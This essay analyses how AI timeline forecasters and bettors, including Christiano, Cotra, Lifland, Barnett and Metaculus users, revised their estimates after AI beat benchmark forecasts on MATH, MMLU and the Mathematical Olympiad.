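Someone who picks these inputs after seeing the result can produce nearly any answer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided this problem with a public bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. They bet on whether AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. He also wrote, before the result was known, that losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

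That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. He should also have updated slightly the other way if he won. The average of his possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the 25% he started with. With an 8% chance of ending at 40%, he should have dropped to 23.7% if no system reached gold.

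Christiano treated his own credibility as a separate matter. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so under the usual formula for weighting experts, that outcome would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying neither of them had particularly careful views. Another reader pointed out that other evidence about the two men was not independent of the bet, and that the bet compared only a few hours of thinking by each. Limited effort is also a reason to discount the 2021 contest, where entrants worked for small prizes. Their errors are weaker evidence of how well people understand AI than an error by someone who had studied the problem for years.

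Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025. By then, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, AI systems could already solve easy and medium problems from elite school competitions, and the gold medal mostly showed that they had become more reliable. This is compatible with Christiano's 15-point change, which was the right size for someone who had heard no AI news since early 2022. Anyone who had followed the field should already have made most of that change gradually, with little left to make after the medal. Someone who had used GPT-4 before learning of the MATH miss in 2023 was in a similar position, because much of what the miss implies about language models was already visible in the product.

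The philosopher Joe Carlsmith infers from the same averaging rule that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance by some date, and is fairly sure that next year's models will lead them to raise it to 20%, should raise their estimate now.

The rule permits a long, slow drift in one direction. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that it can be reasonable for people's probability to creep up for years, without their jumping to the end of the trend. In Cotra's model, for example, there was an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 were enough for transformative AI, given a large but feasible amount of computation. Suppose that if they were not enough, there was a one-in-four chance that progress would visibly stall within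 two years. Seeing no stall would then raise her 80% to 84%. She could have been 95% sure of that small rise in advance, because a 5% chance of falling to zero balanced it.

### A jump or a faster pace

How far a forecaster should shorten a timeline after a miss depends on whether progress jumped ahead once or is consistently faster than expected. In ten months, the MATH record reached a score that the crowd had expected to take almost four years. If that was a one-off jump of 2.9 years, a 30-year timeline becomes about 27 years. If AI was advancing more than four times as fast as expected and continues to, the timeline becomes about 7 years.

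Results from the following year can be used as a rough test of whether progress made a one-time jump or had a lasting change of pace. After a jump, the lead over the forecast stays the same, while a lasting change of pace makes it grow in proportion to the time since August 2021.

| | Lead in June 2022 | Lead in June 2023 after a jump | Lead in June 2023 at a lasting faster pace | Actual lead in June 2023 |
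|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.9 years | 2.9 | about 6 | about 3 to 4 |
| MMLU | 1.7 years | 1.7 | about 3.6 | about 4 to 5 |

MATH looks like a jump and MMLU like a faster pace. The MATH pattern makes sense because little effort had gone into the benchmark by 2021. A reader of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) added that mathematics scores are likely to be jumpy, because a model that learns to do arithmetic or elementary algebra reliably can suddenly solve many problems that depend on it. The MMLU row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the crowd's slow forecast inflates the lead in years and the whole second-year gain came from one model.

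The distinction matters just as much in timeline models based on computing power, which divide the remaining distance by the rate of progress. If transformative AI needs *G* times as much effective computation as the largest training run so far, and the amount available grows *g*-fold each year, it is ln *G* / ln *g* years away. Effective computation counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at Cotra's 2020 model, known as Bio Anchors, and describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude. It reports that Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth a year and that actual growth was 10.7-fold.

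- At 3.6-fold a year, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years to close.
- A one-time tenfold gain shortens that by 1.8 years.
- Growth of 10.7-fold a year shortens it by 9.9 years, to 11.7.

Cotra made a one-time correction in 2022, when she found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She moved the starting point and kept the same growth rate for hardware. Her error about growth turned out to matter more. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of that error came from the improvement in methods, which she had estimated at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. A later version of the model by Tom Davidson gave a median of 2043, which changed to 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Nobody can check 2030 yet, and the blog's main evidence for it is that it matches what people now expect. But the size of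 the change shows how sensitive such models are to the assumed pace of progress.

The 2021 misses contained a hint of this error, since Chinchilla and Minerva both gained a good deal from better methods and data rather than from more computing power. Cotra's argument for discounting such gains is that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, while nobody can yet measure progress on transformative AI and aim at that. The argument fits Minerva well but Chinchilla less well, since Chinchilla came from a search for a better way to train language models in general.

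How far a miss should move a timeline also depends on whether fast growth can last. A reply under Cotra's post points out that spending on training can rise quickly only while it is low, and that the increases will be hard to repeat once single models cost tens of billions of dollars. Some progress that would have come in later decades therefore came in the early 2020s instead. Because growth may slow, results that only keep up with a fast trend are still evidence against an early slowdown. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treated on-trend or slightly above-trend results on software tasks as evidence that fairly fast progress would continue for longer. Further misses in the same direction are also more likely under a lasting change than after a single jump. Planned Obsolescence reports one such miss, in which Cotra's January 2026 forecast of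 the length of software task that AI could complete half the time looked clearly too low by early March.

### How much of a timeline depends on the tests

The worked example implicitly set the link between benchmarks and dates by choosing 15 years for faster progress. With 25 years instead, the two misses together shorten the timeline by 2.9 years rather than 8.8. People differ widely in how closely they tie their actual timelines to benchmarks.

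Some forecasts use test results as a direct input. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Model, which predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. The model uses METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to calculate how much effective computation an automated coder requires. If those measurements are higher than expected, the predicted date moves automatically.

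Cotra's model estimated how much computation transformative AI would need by comparison with the human brain, and it did not take MATH scores as an input. It already assumed that larger language models would keep improving, so their improvement was largely consistent with it. It also gave little basis for predicting how well a particular language model would do on a test. Cotra had therefore been ready to defer to forecasters on near-term results. When those forecasters turned out to be too pessimistic, she had some reason to shorten her timeline but no formula for how much.

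Chinchilla beat the MMLU forecast, but its finding about training data made transformative AI look slightly further off in her calculation. She had assumed that the training text a model needs grows as *N*<sup>0.8</sup>, where *N* is its number of parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows in proportion to *N*. For a model a thousand times larger than today's, that means about four times as much text as she had assumed, and so four times as much computation. At 3.6-fold annual growth in computation, this is a delay of about a year.

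One of her readers found this absurd, because the old way of training still worked, so discovering a cheaper one could only bring AI closer. Another reader explained the disagreement. If we estimate the model's required size from the brain and assume training must follow the best known recipe, a recipe that uses more text costs more. If we instead fix how well the model has to perform, a better recipe always costs less. I think most people would say the first reader was right about the practical effect, but the exchange shows that whether a finding shortens or lengthens a timeline can depend on what the timeline model holds fixed.

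Other people expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for several more decades. Erdil's timeline doesn't depend on low scores, because tests tend to use tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real research projects involve many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Someone with this view could have seen MATH scores reach 50% or 95% and reasonably kept the same date. They would have to change it if AI began to do the untidy work sooner than they expected.

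Mathematics may be an especially weak guide to timelines. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that superhuman AI has taken relatively little research wherever a computer can easily check success, as in board games. Computers can easily check success in mathematics, but not in most jobs. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that outsiders cannot see that benchmark's problems, so they can't tell whether a rise from 30% to 60% means that a model now reasons like a researcher or only that it has solved the remaining problems that needed no real idea.

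For people who expect the decisive step to be AI that automates AI research, fast progress in mathematics and programming could matter more than those fields' share of the economy suggests, because both are close to that work. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* doubted that the 2022 records supported this. He argued that both records came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with enormous computing power, and that automating the researchers would not supply more computers. His point is fair for research at the largest scale, but Minerva's gains from better data and voting show that ideas were also scarce.

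### Widening a timeline or moving it

A result far outside a 90% interval can mean that the forecast's centre was wrong, that the interval was too narrow, or both. Moving the centre affects a timeline differently from widening the interval. The next table starts from a made-up distribution with a median of 30 years, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

| | Median | 90% interval | Arrives within 10 years | Takes over 100 years |
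|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 years | 11 to 80 years | 3% | 2% |
| Wider, same median | 30 years | 6 to 155 years | 14% | 11% |
| Earlier, same relative width | 20 years | 7 to 54 years | 12% | 0.4% |

Widening the distribution raises the chance of arrival within ten years about as much as moving the median a decade earlier. It also makes a very long wait five times as likely, whereas moving the median earlier nearly rules one out.

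Christiano expected that losing his bet would both raise his probability for 2040 and give him evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. Steinhardt's experience with MATH also supports wider intervals. His median forecast for 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the 80% of the AI experts in the XPT, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he attributes the difference to practice, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. The reader who expected mathematics scores to be jumpy thought that even 80% on MATH in 2022 had deserved more than a 5% chance, given how few models anyone had tested, but acknowledged that this was hindsight.

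Timeline models can be too narrow for a similar reason. Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model for using fixed rates of improvement in hardware and methods instead of ranges. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. If it had included a wide range of rates, it would have covered the faster pace, and forecasters could have given that pace more weight as evidence came in, without rebuilding the model.

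The lopsided errors on language benchmarks are an argument for moving the median as well. If forecasters were only overconfident, results should fall below their forecasts about as often as above them, as happened on Metaculus's numeric questions up to 2021. On MATH and MMLU, every result in 2022 and 2023 exceeded the 2021 forecasts. That supports an earlier median to the extent that a timeline depends on language models, and a wider distribution to the extent that it depends on other things.

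Cotra's 2022 update made her timeline earlier and, relative to the time remaining, less certain. The stretch over which her probability rose from 10% to 60% shrank from 32 years to 24. But measured from the date of each forecast, the old stretch ran from 12 to 44 years away and the new one from 4 to 28. The far end was now seven times as distant as the near end, up from less than four times.

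## Updates that forecasters and bettors made

Several people, including Cotra and Eli Lifland, published timelines both before and after the 2022 results. Lifland's case is especially useful because he had also entered the 2021 contest, explained his forecasts and missed badly on both tests.

### Lifland's revision

In 2021, Lifland roughly agreed with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In July 2022, within weeks of the Minerva result, Lifland raised his probability of its arrival by 2036 to about 20% and moved his median date to about 2050.

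The first change multiplies the odds by about 2.25, close to the doubling Christiano had planned if AI won an Olympiad gold medal. The second cuts the expected wait by about a quarter, from 38 years to 28.

Lifland thought the MATH result showed faster progress towards AGI through larger language models. He still doubted that this approach would reach AGI, but less than before, and he decided to trust his scepticism a little less in general. His reasons also included reconsidering his hesitations about shorter timelines and reading the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, who already had a median of 2029 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

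He admitted that he had no clear method for turning a benchmark score into a date. He adjusted by intuition, according to how surprising the result felt, and called this approach "very brittle". He had no model of which abilities AI still lacked, or of what evidence would change his mind about them, and he suspected that very few people did.

One commenter argued for a larger change, saying that because the forecasts had all missed in the same direction, people should also expect human-level AI sooner. Lifland replied that these were only a few data points, and cited weak evidence from Dillon that Metaculus forecasters had expected too much progress. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average AI question, but not enough to strongly outweigh that evidence.

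His caution was reasonable in July 2022, although Dillon's data were already a year old. The commenter also proposed ignoring the details of AI and looking at how long other great technical challenges had taken to solve. A rough collection of cases suggested a median of about 35 years, which the commenter would have shortened because machine learning was moving quickly. Lifland's new median was 28 years away, so the two were closer than they seemed from the argument.

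Lifland's forecast for the International Mathematical Olympiad is easier to judge because the event has happened. He moved his median for an AI gold medal from 2047 to 2033, cutting the expected wait from about 25 years to 11. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, three years after he made this revision, so his new median was still eight years too late.

The revision still improved his forecast. If the logarithm of the waiting time followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (a value made up for illustration), his old median would have implied about a 2% chance of a gold medal by July 2025, and his new one about 10%. Christiano, who knew the competition well, had put the chance at 8% a few months earlier.

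### What moved Lifland later

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's median forecasts over time, with the reasons he remembers.

| Date of forecast | Median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought people drawn to AI safety leaned towards short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | MATH and MMLU, with the other influences above |
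| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of a timeline model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The models published with *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
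| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |

Lifland's 2022 revision moved his median by ten years, and his next one moved it by twelve. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the second change, but he thinks GPT-4 contributed and that he may still have been absorbing Cotra's 2022 update. So he probably had further to move in July 2022, as the commenter had said. That judges him by his own later standards, though, and nobody can yet say which of his medians was best. Since April 2025, his median has moved four years further into the future.

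The dates also refer to different things. In 2021 and 2022 he was forecasting transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. By 2026 he was forecasting an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could exist for some years before it changed the economy, so part of the move from 2060 to 2035 may come from the new definition.

Kokotajlo, by comparison, had expected fast progress before the contest resolved, and he later said that things had gone mostly as he expected after early 2022. His median moved from 2029 to 2027 by the end of 2022, when he was working at OpenAI, and then back to the end of 2030 by January 2026. His median and Lifland's were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in 2026, nearly all because Lifland changed his forecast.

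Other members of Samotsvety also had fairly short timelines by early 2023, although the group had expected slow progress on MATH. That January, Samotsvety (2023) gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, and their medians averaged 2041. They defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine. The members disagreed widely, with one giving a median of 2035 and another 2060.

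In 2022, Lifland said he was working on a better model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* describes the August 2026 version of that model, which predicts the arrival of an automated coder from three measures: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, those companies' revenue, and the length of coding tasks AI can complete. None of these is a score on MATH or MMLU. Lifland still moves the model's date later because the model may contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of suitable training data could slow progress.

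He and his co-authors reported slightly shorter timelines in that update. They also changed the question again and now forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Any slowdown that governments impose would make the real date later than the forecast.

### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline.

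They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and 3:1 odds in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 against $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

These odds did not directly test the claim that had prompted the bet. To break even, Helm-Burger had to believe that two milestones were at least 75% likely by 2030. One critic pointed out that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably decline. Anyone expecting a catastrophe also had little use for winnings in 2030, so the small number of takers was weak evidence that people did not believe in short timelines.

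Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. When they made the bet, Barnett said he thought he would probably lose but the odds made it worth taking. He saw a large gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI transforming the economy.

After Minerva, Barnett lowered his chances of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are the break-even points, so by his own estimate both bets now had an expected value of zero. He moved his median date for AGI only "a few years" earlier because he thought the result mostly showed that MATH was easy. When Tomás B. suggested replacing MATH with a harder milestone and betting again, Barnett declined, saying that he had been careless the first time and did not want to research a replacement.

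His milestone-by-milestone retrospective apparently dates from 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | Scores were heading above 90%, and guessing already gives 25% |
| A training run using over 10<sup>30</sup> operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would easily reach it |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | It required only basic competence at competition problems |
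| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, in one attempt | Wrong programs could pass the benchmark's tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | Still difficult |
| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in their lives |

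He could have checked the computing milestone, for example, before betting. If spending on the largest training run doubled every six months from about $10 million in 2022, it would reach roughly $1.3 billion in three and a half years.

A reader thought Barnett was now too dismissive of MMLU, given how poorly untrained people and GPT-3 had done on it. The reader was right that a score of 80% would be hard for a person, but the trend mattered more for Barnett's forecast because he had needed to judge how soon a machine would reach that score.

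Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, less than a year after making the bet, because he thought he would almost certainly lose and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting. He had not yet lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects, and he was not convinced that a company would very soon spend $1 billion on training one model. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

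Their judgement proved correct, as two milestones happened more than five months before the earlier deadline. The MATH record had reached 94.8% without a calculator by the start of 2025, and the Olympiad gold followed in July. The gold counted because Barnett and Besiroglu had adopted Christiano's criteria, under which he lost his own bet to Yudkowsky.

### Why Barnett could lose and keep a long timeline

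A reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim, which implied dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. This doesn't follow, because the milestones could happen decades before AI transforms the world. If almost none of them had happened by 2026, however, that would have been strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, since a system near AGI should manage most of them.

Barnett had thought he was more likely than not to lose the 2030 bet, so losing it could justify only a limited update. By Bayes' rule, learning that an event has happened can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most one over the probability he had given the event. The loss alone could therefore at most double his probability of a short timeline. After Minerva, he put his chance of losing at 75%, so the loss could then raise his probability of a short timeline by at most a third. Losing unusually early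 could be stronger evidence, but only if he had not expected to lose that early.

In March 2023 he said that, over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other setbacks to delay the second milestone until well after the first.

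He had already published the 2047 median in December 2022, in *Updating my AI timelines*, where he defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by more than 30% in a year, or has a comparably significant effect. He thought the single most likely year was around 2035. His median was later because he allowed for delays and for a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong.

ChatGPT and other language models had led him to think that long chains of reasoning were a smaller obstacle than he had believed. He did not think ChatGPT had major new abilities, but through it he saw what GPT-3 could already do, because he had never been good at writing prompts for the older model. His other reasons were that his own timeline model gave a median of 2037, that he now expected larger training budgets, and that he thought early AI progress might speed up later progress. He did not list MATH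 as a reason.

Two of his other reasons give little evidence about what AI can do. One was that almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines. He tried to adjust for people following each other, but many of them had probably reacted to the same chatbot, so their views were not independent evidence. The other was that he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by three to ten years instead of twenty. That 10 to 17 year reduction could explain much of the 23-year change in his timeline, even if his view of the technology stayed the same.

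Barnett's July 2022 response to Minerva was defensible given what he thought it showed, and he admitted that he had not looked at the problems. His larger failure was offering to bet money on milestones he had not examined. Besiroglu conceded without giving a new date for AGI, so his concession does not show how far his own timeline moved.

### Steinhardt's stated changes

In August 2021, before any results came in, Steinhardt reported that the contest's forecasts had persuaded him to expect much more AI progress over the next four years than he had before.

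His first-year review drew a conclusion about safety rather than AGI timelines. Only the score on an adversarial image benchmark had fallen short of its forecast. He found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were becoming capable faster than they were becoming safe, and he hoped for more safety research. One benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad comparison, but doing more safety research does not require knowing when AGI will arrive.

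A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he was more optimistic that experts could forecast AI accurately if they had some training and a reason to try. Neither review gives a timeline. One reader recalled him arguing at earlier meetings that AGI was 80 years away, and asked whether he still thought so. The recollection is second-hand, so it is not a reliable baseline for measuring how his views changed.

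### The Metaculus AGI dates

Metaculus forecasts changed often enough to be compared with particular events. A blogger who occasionally checked one of the site's AGI questions recorded the forecast dates in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). The dates match those for the site's question about "weakly general AI", whose criteria include passing a Turing test and scoring well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test.

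| Date checked | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 |
| 22 June 2022 | 5 March 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 |

Google released Minerva on 30 June, between the third and fourth checks, and the forecast date was 16 days later at the fourth check than at the third. That change is too small to mean anything, since the date had moved by about five months in under three hours on 19 April. The large shift, to a date three years earlier, came between April and June, before Minerva's release. Some forecasters may have taken longer to react, but the forecast did not shift suddenly after Minerva's MATH result, even though the question included a mathematics exam.

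Metaculus forecasters did react on a narrower question. According to a reader of Steinhardt's review, their predicted wait for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad fell from ten years to seven. It was sensible to treat this question differently from one about general intelligence, since Minerva was much more direct evidence about mathematics. Seven years was still too long, as the medal came after three.

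The forecasts moved more over the following winter. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the Metaculus medians on 31 October 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for a more demanding version. On 24 March 2023, ten days after the GPT-4 announcement, Chris_Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the forecasts were now a little over two years and about ten years away, or roughly 2025 and 2033. In under five months, the forecast date for the more demanding version had dropped by about seven years.

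OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, so these dates don't show how much each one affected the forecasts. The blogger checked in December, nine days after ChatGPT's release, and thought the release had not moved the weak AGI date by much. GPT-4's MMLU score may have contributed to the change in March, but forecasters could also use the model or watch others use it, and that kind of evidence had changed Barnett's mind.

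Metaculus's forecast dates were also inconsistent with each other. A reader noticed that the forecast time from weak AGI to superintelligence, which was a separate question, was shorter than the gap between the dates for weak AGI and AGI, although superintelligence should come last. Different groups of people may have answered each question, and few of them had reason to check that the answers were consistent.

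Another reader plotted the history of the more demanding question and found that the predicted date had moved about 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. Extending that trend put AGI in October 2025. The trend was much steeper from the start of 2022, and extending only that part put AGI on October 31, 2023. Both dates have passed, and Lifland's median in January 2026 was still nine years away.
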